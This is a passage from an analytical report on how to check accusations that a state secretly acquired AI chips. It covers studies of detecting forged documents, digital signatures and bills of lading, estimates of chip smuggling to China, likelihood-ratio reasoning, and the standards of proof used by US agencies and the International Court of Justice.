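The claim about military ties has a similar weakness. The State Department official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry, but Reuters could not verify this. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a tender may mention the company only because the buyer wants a server that can run them. Contracts with DeepSeek itself would be stronger evidence. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that no public record had identified DeepSeek as a military contractor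 when Nvidia gave it technical support.

To attribute DeepSeek's chip purchases to China under Article 8, an accuser would need evidence that a state body had instructed DeepSeek to buy the chips or had directed or controlled the purchase. Even a signed contract to supply software to the PLA would not be enough.

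## What tests show about detecting forged documents

When an accuser does hand over documents, a checker can examine them before asking a bank or an airline for its records. There appears to be no published test of how well anyone detects forged end-user certificates or air waybills. The closest evidence comes from experiments with handwriting, receipts, bank statements and identity cards.

### Handwriting examiners

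The largest test of handwriting examiners predates today's image generators. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, asked each of 86 practising examiners to make 100 comparisons over about ten months. For each comparison, the examiner saw a piece of writing by an unknown person, usually half a page, and up to five samples from one known writer. The possible answers were "written" by that person, "probably written", "no conclusion", "probably not written" and "not written".

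When the writers were different people, examiners wrongly answered "written" in 3.1% of cases (the false-positive rate) and "probably written" in another 4.8%. When the writer was the same, they wrongly answered "not written" in 1.1% of cases (the false-negative rate) and "probably not" in another 2.1%. They often avoided giving a definite answer, and gave the correct one in 54% of same-writer cases and only 30% of different-writer cases.

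Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this method treats "no conclusion" as a correct answer. Leaving those answers out raises the false-positive rate to 3.6%. Kukucka also wanted to count wrong "probably written" answers as errors, which would bring the rate to about 9%. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), the researchers said that examiners use "probably" deliberately to express a weaker conclusion. That is fair, but a sanctions committee that reads "probably signed by the director" as a yes should expect the higher error rate.

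None of these rates applies directly to a forged certificate. The test included no signatures, and no writer was trying to imitate another. An examiner checking a forged director's signature has only a few letters to compare, and the forger has tried to make them look genuine. Some real cases would be easier than the test, because the researchers chose writers with similar handwriting and left out the easy pairs. The examiners also worked alone and from digital images, whereas a laboratory would normally have a second examiner review the conclusion.

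### Receipts and bank statements made with AI

*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 935 receipts generated by OpenAI's models and 300 genuine ones. Thirty people rated how realistic the receipts looked, typically spending 14 seconds on each. The researchers did not directly ask them whether a receipt was fake, so they counted a rating of 3 or less out of 5 as a verdict of "fake".

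| Who judged | AI receipts caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| 30 people | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |

Grok 4 caught almost every fake because it labelled almost everything fake, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The human figures depend heavily on the cut-off. If a rating of 4 had also counted as "fake", people would have caught 93% of the AI receipts and wrongly flagged 31% of the genuine ones.

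The best models did well mainly because they checked the sums, while the human raters judged only appearance. Claude flagged an incorrect total on 97% of the AI receipts, since the image generator had drawn plausible digits without calculating anything. A forger who prepares an invoice in a spreadsheet will not make this mistake. Zhang and colleagues estimated that Claude would have done nearly as well without checking the arithmetic, because it also noticed implausible addresses and goods that did not suit the shop. Both the generator and the detectors in this test are now several generations old.

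Even with a low rate of false alarms, most of the documents flagged in a large file can be genuine. Suppose a dossier contains 200 documents and someone has altered only the three that name the final recipient. At Claude's rates, software would flag all three and about 14 genuine documents, and a checker would need other evidence to tell them apart.

It might also miss the three, because a small alteration to a genuine document is harder to spot than a wholly invented receipt. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers used GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI image model, to change totals, dates and transaction numbers on more than 3,000 receipts and business forms. People picked out the fakes 50.1% of the time, about as good as guessing.

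Professionals may overrate their ability to spot forged documents. In late 2025, *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, quoted a specialist who had "yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". The specialist would not have counted any fake receipts they had mistaken for real ones.

The experiment closest to a doctored procurement trail used bank statements, payslips and tax forms. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 47 genuine PDFs belonging to one volunteer and had AI agents replace the volunteer's name, address and account numbers with those of three invented loan applicants. This produced 134 forged files that kept the original amounts, dates and layouts. An invoice altered to accuse state X could similarly keep the real price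 and date but name a different end user.

Three people with experience of reviewing loans each received one applicant's file. They knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the documents. They returned 132 judgements, of which 115 were "clear". Only 14 of the 132 (10.6%) contained a concern that traced back to the forgery, and all 14 were about numbers that did not match, such as an account number that changed between two parts of the same statement.

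The reviewers were much better at noticing contradictions within a document than between documents.

| Contradiction in the identifying numbers | Judgements | Judgements that picked up the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 |
| Only with another document in the file | 78 | 5 |
| None found by the researchers | 31 | 0 |

No reviewer identified a forgery by its appearance. In seven cases, reviewers thought that transactions looked cropped or that the background was inconsistent, but the genuine statements looked exactly the same. Someone relying on such signs could easily mistake an authentic invoice for a forgery.

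This was a very small study, and the reviewers earned only $25 or $30 each for a job advertised as taking one to three hours. All the files were forged, so the study could not measure how often the reviewers would have raised false alarms. The researchers work for a company that sells fraud-detection software. They knowingly left the contradictions in, so a more careful forger would have given the reviewers less to find. Still, a checker can do the comparison that worked best thoroughly, by listing every serial number, account number and company number in the trail and looking for any that should match but do not.

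### Detectors that meet an unfamiliar forgery

Software can also look for traces that people can't see, such as slight irregularities around replaced text. Detectors learn to find these traces from example forgeries, and they are less accurate when a forgery was made with a tool missing from those examples. Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, trained a detector to sort images of text into genuine, partly edited and wholly generated. It was right 93% of the time on familiar generators and 81% on unfamiliar ones. On forgeries that people had made by hand with four commercial apps, it was right 62% of the time and seldom found the altered words. Qu and colleagues suggest that the apps' final processing hides the traces.

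A competition on identity cards had a similar result. In Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues' *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (2025), 26 teams trained detectors on invented cards, and the organisers tested them on both invented cards and about 20,000 images of real identity documents. The winning team had an F1 score of 0.991 on the invented cards but 0.719 on the real documents. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The winning team also noticed that the organisers' genuine and forged training images had different levels of compression. A detector could learn to recognise the compression instead of the forgery, and would then fail on files prepared differently.

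In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing detectors on documents that included invoices and receipts. Half the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would score about 50%. The best detector averaged 70.2%. On documents generated with GPT-Image-2, one detector scored 74% and the other eight scored between 47% and 51%.

The results were worst for documents that were digital from the start, as most invoices now are. No detector scored above 51.1% on those edited by an AI model, and several were wrong far more often than right. Fu's team then trained its own detector on documents. This training raised the average across all the tests to 85.3%, but the detector still scored exactly 50% on one of the two sets of edited digital files.

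Fu and colleagues also found that most detectors they examined worked better on densely printed areas than on blank paper. Many programs analyse only the centre of an image. A checker should therefore run such a program on the blocks of text that matter, such as the recipient's name and address.

Newer detectors may do better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.8% accuracy on GPT-Image-2 pictures overall, but an average score of 78.7 out of 100 on altered documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document forgery, finds that AI edits still leave uneven traces, partly because an identity card's fixed layout and typeface allow little room for error. Invoices have no official template, so a checker can obtain other invoices that the same seller issued in the same month and compare them.

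### Originals, native files and scans

The form a document arrives in limits what an examiner can test. A native file is one in its original format, such as the PDF an accounting program produced.

| Form | What an examiner can look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paper original | Type and age of ink, features of the paper, dents from writing on another sheet | A forger may have real stationery |
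| Native file | Dates, software, leftover text, earlier saved versions | Anyone can change or remove this information |
| Scan or photograph | Layout, wording, arithmetic, traces of image editing | The age of the ink and the history of the file are lost |

Ultraviolet and infrared light can show that two inks differ even if they look identical. Pen pressure leaves dents in the sheets underneath, and a laboratory can make these dents visible. If two certificates were supposedly signed a year apart in different countries, but one has dents from the signature on the other, that account of the signing is false.

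A native file contains metadata, or information about the file itself, such as when it was created and with which program. Some PDFs also keep earlier versions after an edit. In the loan experiment, the original owner's name was still in the bookmarks of the forged payslips, but none of the reviewers mentioned it, and their software may not have displayed it. Metadata can also be misleading. If an invoice is dated March but the file was created in June, the invoice may be forged, or the seller may have exported a new copy in June.

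These tests can perform differently on the same papers, as an American newspaper's mistake shows. On 25 April 2003 *The Christian Science Monitor* reported on six documents indicating that Iraq had paid George Galloway, a British member of parliament, $10 million over 11 years. Galloway denied it. The papers came from an Iraqi general who said he had taken them from a house used by one of Saddam Hussein's sons. After a British newspaper, *The Mail on Sunday*, reported that documents from the same general were fakes, the *Monitor* had its own examined and published the results in *Galloway papers deemed forgeries*.

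Two graduate students, one of whom had worked on captured Iraqi files, found nothing wrong with the papers. The stationery had the correct version of the Iraqi flag for each period, and two of the dates matched visits that Galloway had made to Iraq. Gerald Richards, a former head of the FBI's document unit, then studied the papers under ultraviolet and infrared light and also found no sign of forgery.

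Hassan Mneimneh, who ran an archive of some 3.2 million Iraqi government documents, was suspicious of the papers from the start. The handwritten dates looked almost identical across 11 years. The filing numbers Iraqi officials normally added were missing, and requests had passed through the bureaucracy in only two or three days. The papers also stated names and amounts, although genuine records of secret payments avoided naming the person paid.

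Finally, the chemist Valery Aginsky tested the ink. Ink usually stops ageing within about two years, but the ink on the papers dated 1992 and 1993 was still changing at the same rate as the ink on a paper dated 2003. Aginsky estimated a 90% probability that the papers dated 1992 and 1993 had been written recently. The *Monitor* apologised, and in March 2004 Galloway accepted libel damages from it, according to Dawn's *US paper apologizes to Galloway* (2004).

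Ink dating worked here because the papers were supposed to be ten years old, but it would be less helpful with AI chips. In June 2026, the ink on a certificate dated March 2026 would still be fresh whether the date was true or false. Many invoices never have ink on them. In 2003, only a few private American laboratories did such tests, and American courts generally did not accept the results. Mneimneh's method is easier to apply to AI chips, because any company that has sold servers for several years has an archive of its own paperwork.

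### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is the result of a calculation, attached to a file, not a picture of a handwritten name. Suppose Ardent Rack Systems, the seller in the Johor example, signs its invoice digitally. Its software computes a hash of the file, the same kind of short code a manufacturer could publish for its shipping ledger. The software then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number only Ardent should have, to produce the signature.

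The recipient's software recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature using Ardent's public key, a matching number that anyone may have. The check fails if someone has changed "Tanjung Lark" to another name since Ardent signed. A certificate from a company that verifies identities links the public key to Ardent. The checker should confirm that the certificate was valid on the day of signing and that an independent service recorded the time.

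A valid signature shows that someone with Ardent's key signed this exact file. It does not show that the invoice is true, because Ardent can sign a false invoice. Someone may also have stolen the key, or the certificate may belong to a different company with a similar name. Ren and colleagues cite research on ways to hide or replace content even in signed PDFs, so a checker should use up-to-date software and inspect the version that the signature covers. Printing or scanning the file removes the signature's protection. Many honest sellers do not sign their invoices digitally, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery.

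Electronic bills of lading add a record of who has held the document. With many sea shipments, whoever has the original paper bill can claim the cargo, so a copy must not pass as the original. An electronic system ensures this by keeping a register of holders. The carrier issues the bill on a shared platform, which records the shipper as its only holder. When the shipper transfers the bill to a bank or buyer, the platform logs the time and the new holder. At the port, the last holder surrenders the bill to the carrier in exchange for the goods, and nobody can transfer it after that.

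A checker with access to that log can see whether the carrier issued the bill, when, and who held it afterwards. An electronic bill is no better than a paper one as evidence of what the crates held.

Few past shipments have such a log. The Digital Container Shipping Association, an industry body, estimated that 1.2% of container lines' bills of lading were electronic in 2021. In 2023, nine large lines pledged to issue half their bills electronically within five years and all their bills by 2030. The electronic share has grown since 2021, but a bill from 2024 or 2025 will probably be on paper or an ordinary PDF.

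AI servers usually travel by air. In 2019, airlines made the electronic air waybill their default on routes where the law allows it. This waybill is a data message between the forwarder and the airline, so a dossier would probably contain only a printout. The airline can check the printout against its own copy of the message.

### Why outside records are usually stronger

A leftover name in a file or a filing number in the wrong format is still good evidence that someone has tampered with a document, though not of who did it. If an examiner finds no such flaws, that is now only weak evidence that the document is genuine, because a careful forger remains almost as plausible a source as an honest seller.

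A forger can check and correct a document before releasing it, but cannot do the same with records that others hold. A checker who doubts the Johor invoice should therefore ask Ardent for its own copy of number 4471, using contact details from a source independent of the invoice. If Ardent's copy names a different end user, the checker can compare the two versions line by line. If it names the same one, Ardent may have written the false line itself, and records from the airline and the bank are better evidence.

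## How much a consistent trail should persuade

Suppose the airline, the bank and the server maker all confirm the details on the Johor invoice. How much this should persuade a checker depends on how common real smuggling is and how likely the same confirmations would be if someone had invented the sale.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two methods, one that counts chips leaving legal supply chains and one that counts chips on sale in China.

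For the diversion method, Epoch AI listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of that. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming that about 80% of the reporting is accurate. It also raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that about 25% of smuggling is detected. It based that detection rate on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

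A rough calculation shows how much depends on the detection rate. Epoch AI thinks that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints of these ranges, plus the smaller cases, add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents.

> 191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 610,000

The estimate would be about 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10%, and 191,000 with a rate of 80%. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws each input at random from a range, gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

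The resale method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion results. Averaging narrows the range of uncertainty, which is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors. The methods share some evidence, including reported deals for 2,400 and 4,800 chips, so the published range is probably too narrow.

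Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024. It started from about 70 sellers who openly advertised restricted chips, 25 of whom *The Wall Street Journal* had verified. CNAS also allowed for a few cloud companies that might buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send some of them to China. Its researchers put a 5% chance on the whole approach being wrong.

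ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, then took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 | Online sellers and news reports |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS for 2024, then news reports and the Supermicro charges |
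| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Indictments, news reports and CNAS's figures for sellers |

The overlap between the three ranges is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The customs gap that Juniewicz found between Malaysia and China is better corroboration that large-scale smuggling happens, because it comes from different data. However, the gap may also have innocent causes.

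New accusations also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro charges raised it by 30%. In November 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cited a report in The Information that Alice Huang had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That report relied on two people who know her, and some of the chips may be ones Megaspeed bought. By comparison, all the allegations on Epoch AI's list in April added up to about 157,000 chips.

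This creates a risk of circular reasoning. If researchers unknowingly included a forged accusation in their estimate, the estimate would rise and the next forgery would seem more plausible. A checker should therefore leave the disputed trail out of any figure used to judge it.

### Why common smuggling helps both sides

Epoch AI's median estimate equals nearly 1,300 orders the size of the Johor one. If smuggling happens on that scale, a whistleblower or spy has many genuine trails to find, so an accusation is more likely to be true than if smuggling were rare.

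A false trail is easier to believe when it fits what the reader already expects. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer applied experimental psychology to military deception and concluded that it seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. He also found that people tend to fit contradictory information into their existing view, so a leak that should expose the deception often doesn't. A reader who has followed the smuggling cases already expects a Singapore seller, a Malaysian shell company and a hidden Chinese buyer.

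None of the estimates gives the probability that a particular dossier is genuine, which depends on how many real and forged dossiers people put forward. Nobody has counted either. Epoch AI's 80% is an assumption about indictments and investigative journalism, so it would be a mistake to apply it to papers from an anonymous source. The estimates also cover only chips that reached China, whoever bought them, so they are no guide to how often other countries smuggle chips and little guide to how often the buyer is a government.

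### Odds and likelihood ratios

If a checker thinks there is a 20% chance that a trail is genuine and an 80% chance that someone invented it, the odds that it is genuine are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if the trail is genuine divided by its probability if the trail is invented. The checker updates the odds by multiplying them by this ratio.

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

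Suppose the checker asks the airline whether it carried cargo of the right weight on the right day. The figures here are assumed. If the sale was real, there is only a 75% chance of finding such a cargo, because a smuggler might have split it up. If someone invented the sale, there is a 15% chance that a suitable cargo happened to fly that day. Finding one is therefore five times as likely if the sale was real as if it was invented.

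| Evidence | Odds that the trail is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One check that favours it 5 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Three independent checks, each 5 to 1 | 31.25 to 1 | 97% |
| Three checks that repeat one leaked file | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |

If three independent checks each multiply the odds that the trail is genuine by 5, together they multiply those odds by 125. The checks could use the airline's record of the weight, a bank's record of the payment and the manufacturer's record of the first sale. If a data vendor, a newspaper and a foreign ministry have all copied the same leaked file, they count as only one check.

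The starting odds also matter. A checker who thought smuggling was common, and so started at 4 to 1 that the trail was genuine, would be 95% sure of it after a single 5-to-1 check. If a forged trail passed that check by luck, this checker would be badly misled, while one who started at 1 to 4 would still have serious doubts.

Now suppose the serial numbers on the packing list don't match the manufacturer's records, and that a mismatch has a probability of 0.9 if someone invented the trail and 0.3 if the diversion is real. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one-third. The odds that the diversion is real therefore fall from 31.25 to 1 to about 10.4 to 1, which lowers the probability only from 97% to about 91%.

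The drop is small because real smugglers falsify records too. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved swapped serial-number stickers, and CNAS cites dealers who relabelled shipments as tea or toys. If smugglers kept honest records, so that a mismatch had only a 1% chance of appearing in a real diversion, the same finding would lower the probability from 97% to 26%.

The mismatch matters much more when the case rests on one leaked file, where it lowers the probability from 56% to 29%. The checker therefore needs to establish whether the earlier checks were independent before deciding how much weight to give the mismatch.

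These calculations consider only two explanations, a genuine trail and an invented one. A forger may instead have changed the final recipient in the records of a real sale. For example, there might be a 20% chance that X received the servers, a 40% chance that country Y received them and someone altered the papers to blame X, and a 40% chance that there was no sale. The airline, the bank and the manufacturer would give the same answers whether the servers went to X or Y.

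| Explanation | Before the checks | After three checks of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| X received the servers | 20% | 33% |
| Y received them, and someone altered the papers | 40% | 66% |
| There was no sale | 40% | Less than 1% |

The three checks almost rule out an invented sale, but Y is still twice as likely as X to have the servers. If one independent finding about the last delivery favoured X by 5 to 1 over each of the other two explanations, the probability that X has them would rise to 71%. Further checks of the original sale would hardly change that probability.

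Evidence loses weight when its source is unreliable, and the strongest evidence loses the most. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, gives an example in which a finding that favours one explanation by about 13 to 1 favours it by only about 4 to 1 if it comes from a witness who lies one time in six. A leaked memo in which an official of X orders the servers would be almost conclusive if authentic, but its weight is limited by the checker's confidence in whoever supplied it. Several weaker records from unrelated sources can together carry more weight.

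### Agreement with a hidden common cause

A checker can rarely be certain that sources are independent. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied the effect of a small chance that one hidden fault affects all the evidence. One of their examples is witnesses identifying a suspect in a police line-up.

Gunn and colleagues assumed that in a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. They started from an even chance of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up was biased. If every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three witnesses, then falls as more are added. Real witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty person, so a long run of witnesses all picking the suspect suggests that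 something is wrong with the line-up.

The same reasoning limits how much any number of checks can support the Johor trail. This example assumes that, if someone invented the sale, there is a 5% chance that the forger also controlled or had planted every record the checker consults. In that case, each check would succeed as often as it would for a real sale. Allowing for this possibility, three successful checks raise the probability that the sale was real from 20% to 81%, not 97%.

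| Chance that the forger of an invented trail is behind all the records | After three successful checks | After any number of successful checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | Approaches 100% |
| 1% | 93% | At most 96% |
| 5% | 81% | At most 83% |
| 20% | 55% | At most 56% |

Once the checker has three good confirmations, the best use of time may be to investigate whether they share an origin. It would help to know who put the accuser in touch with each record-holder, when each record was created and whether the same intermediary handled all the records.

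A perfectly consistent trail can also be a reason to look more closely. Genuine trade papers often differ in small ways, for example when one shows gross weight and another the airline's chargeable weight. Papers written together by one forger may agree more closely than papers from five separate companies. Close agreement is weak evidence of forgery, because some companies keep excellent records. But *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, warns that people give too much weight to whether evidence is consistent and too little to whether it is reliable. It adds that impressions often persist after the evidence behind them has been completely discredited.

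### What the accuser chose to release

The likelihood ratios above assume that the checker chose what to examine. But the accuser usually chooses which papers to release, and this selection can make ordinary coincidences look like proof.

Suppose an accuser has 20 internal documents from a Singapore server dealer and publishes two, both of which mention the laboratory in X. Assume each document has a 30% chance of mentioning the laboratory if the dealer was supplying it, and a 10% chance if the dealer had only sent it brochures and quotations. Someone who thought the two documents were a random sample would calculate a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3, or 9 to 1.

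But the accuser searched all 20. The chance of finding at least two mentions among them is 99% if the dealer was supplying the laboratory and 61% if it was not. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.6 to 1, so the two documents are weak evidence even if both are authentic and complete.

A checker should ask how many documents the accuser obtained, how the accuser searched them and whether an examiner can see the rest. The 18 withheld documents might include a refund, a cancelled order or a delivery to someone else. If the accuser has a good reason to withhold them, such as protecting a source, an examiner who has promised confidentiality could read the full collection. If nobody outside the accuser's organisation can see the full collection, the checker should use the lower likelihood ratio.

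Genuine leaked records can also make a forgery harder to detect, as the real client lists did in the Clearstream case. If a dossier has 200 documents and only three are altered, a checker who picks ten at random has an 86% chance of missing all three. Ten successful checks would show that the accuser had some real material, which probably nobody doubted. The documents to test are those that connect the sale to X, because there is no case against X without them.

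An accuser can also easily attach a claim to an unexplained shortage in real records. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's hardware could in principle have gone anywhere, so someone could claim that 512 of them went to X without contradicting any public figure. The shortage would not support that claim. The accuser would need serial numbers that the manufacturer could trace to Megaspeed, and evidence that those machines were in X.

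An accuser may also release several weak trails and argue that they cannot all be wrong. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, give the arithmetic behind this argument. If two independent charges each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 96%. They then examine how people would behave if a judge decided cases by this combined probability. In their model, someone may commit several offences, each seen by one witness, and witnesses fear retaliation if their accusation fails.

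When the punishment is severe and the judge asks only whether at least one offence occurred, accusations become uninformative and offences become frequent. With two possible offences, the offender never commits both, so a witness who has seen one expects the other witness to have seen nothing and hesitates to speak alone. Accusations become highly informative and offences become rare when the judge considers each charge separately.

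The model fits chip accusations imperfectly, since the person who supplies a dossier may not have witnessed anything. But the 96% figure also depends on the two charges being independent, and one forger could have written both dossiers. Each of five separate trails against X should be judged on its own evidence. Pei and Strulovici also found that lighter punishment can make accusations more informative.

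### What it costs to make outside records agree

The best argument for trusting a well-confirmed trail is that forging one would be difficult and expensive. A single invoice is cheap to forge, but to make an airline, two banks, a manufacturer and two customs services confirm it, the forger would have to deceive or recruit someone at each, or arrange real payments and real cargo. Each person involved might talk, and real transactions create further records. A checker who finds a matching payment should therefore trace where the money went next. If it returned to the sender through another company, the payment may have been staged.

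Suppose a forger has a one-in-five chance of getting a false match at any one record-holder. With four unrelated record-holders, the chance of a false match at all four is 1 in 625.

The weakness in this argument is that one government may control several of the record-holders. A state can give orders to its customs service and company registrar, and it may own the airline and the bank. If it controls three of the four record-holders, one decision could falsify all three records, and the chance of a complete set of false matches rises to 1 in 25. The checker should then count the three confirmations as one.

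| Record | Who could falsify or withhold it | Who else may have a matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Export declaration | Customs in the exporting country | Customs in the importing country |
| Payment | The sender's bank, or a government that controls it | The recipient's bank, and any bank between them |
| Air waybill | The airline, or a state that owns it | The cargo handler at the destination airport |
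| Serial numbers | The manufacturer, or a government that puts pressure on it | The server maker |
| Company register entry | The registrar, or its government | The agent that formed the company |

For each row, the checker should look for someone outside the control of both the accusing state and the accused one. The same rule applies to evidence of innocence. If X's customs service, state bank and laboratory all deny the purchase, their denials count as one because the same government controls all three.

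Forging records takes effort even for a state that controls the agencies keeping them. Officials in several agencies would have to cooperate and keep quiet, perhaps for years, and the forged entries would have to fit with the ordinary records around them. In the Gchine case, the altered date was exposed because the notice's number came from a public sequence that included unrelated companies. The objection is strongest when a government controls its agencies tightly and few outsiders can inspect their files.

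Physical limits are harder for a government to falsify. Grunewald applies one to OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred, so it is implausible that OBON was running them all itself. This test works only for large claims. The 64 servers in the Johor example would need about 0.65 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply without anyone noticing.

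The checker's behaviour also affects whether people attempt forgery. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) analyses a game in which a sender may lie and the receiver has an imperfect lie detector. It proves that detectors set to catch more lies produce more honest behaviour than detectors set to avoid false alarms. In a dispute over chips, false alarms could lead a checker to reject genuine evidence, so the result is most useful for early screening, where a suspicious document leads only to a request for more records.

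Committing in advance to random checks can also help deter forgery. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use over time. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. The game concerns a state that might break a rule, but a similar policy could deter a state that expects to make several accusations from forging evidence. The examiner would promise to contact a random selection of record-holders about every dossier. Announcing a fixed budget for these checks would be unwise, because a forger would face no further checks once it ran out.

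## Who would examine a disputed trail, and by what standard

No existing body has the job of deciding whether a state has secretly bought AI chips in breach of an international limit. The bodies that come closest decide different questions, and documents that would persuade one of them could completely fail to persuade another.

### What invoices alone could achieve

A US jury can convict someone of smuggling only if prosecutors prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Before jurors see an invoice, prosecutors must give the judge grounds to think it is genuine, usually testimony or a written certificate from someone at the company that kept it. If the Johor invoice came from an anonymous leak, prosecutors would have neither. They would also have to prove that the goods moved and that the defendant knowingly broke the law. Invoices alone might get them a search warrant, which requires only probable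 cause, but probably not a conviction.

The threshold for the Entity List is much lower. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets officials list a company if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A September 2025 rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, repeated this wording. An invoice that names a seller, a date and 64 servers contains specific facts. If the committee that makes these decisions believed the invoice, it could list Tanjung Lark on that document alone.

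The company would find such a mistake hard to undo. It would get no hearing before being listed. Afterwards, BIS may remove a company that is "no longer engaged" in the conduct and unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. A company that never engaged in the conduct would have to persuade officials that their evidence was wrong, perhaps without seeing it. Decisions can also be slow despite the low threshold. Stanciuc reports that four US departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months before the Commerce Department acted.

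The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so a chip treaty would need a clause accepting it. In Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007, the court held that it needs "fully conclusive" evidence both to establish charges of exceptional gravity and to attribute the acts to a state. For less grave breaches, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The breach of a chip cap would probably fall under this second standard.

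A set of invoices would not meet even that standard. In 2003 the court considered a US claim that Iran had laid the mine that damaged a US frigate in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Serial numbers typed on a packing list are much weaker evidence than numbers read from real mines.

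The International Court of Justice most recently applied its approach in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), ruling by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the majority was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces intended to destroy a substantial part of the group, while the six dissenters thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, notes that the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

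That test concerns intent, but a tribunal would face a similar problem with a circumstantial trail of chip purchases. Klamberg wants courts to ask whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes the accusation. Suppose X argues that Tanjung Lark's director bought the servers for profit. The evidence may support that explanation, but the explanation doesn't exclude an order from X, since the director could profit by filling one. If X argues that the servers went to Y, that would exclude the accusation, and the tribunal would have to test it.

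The UN Security Council sometimes appoints a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions. In 2006 a Council working group recommended methods for these panels in a report (S/2006/997). Panels that cite the report say it recommends relying, where possible, on verified, genuine documents and on what they see on site. If they cannot visit a place, they should look for several independent sources and give more weight to people with first-hand knowledge.

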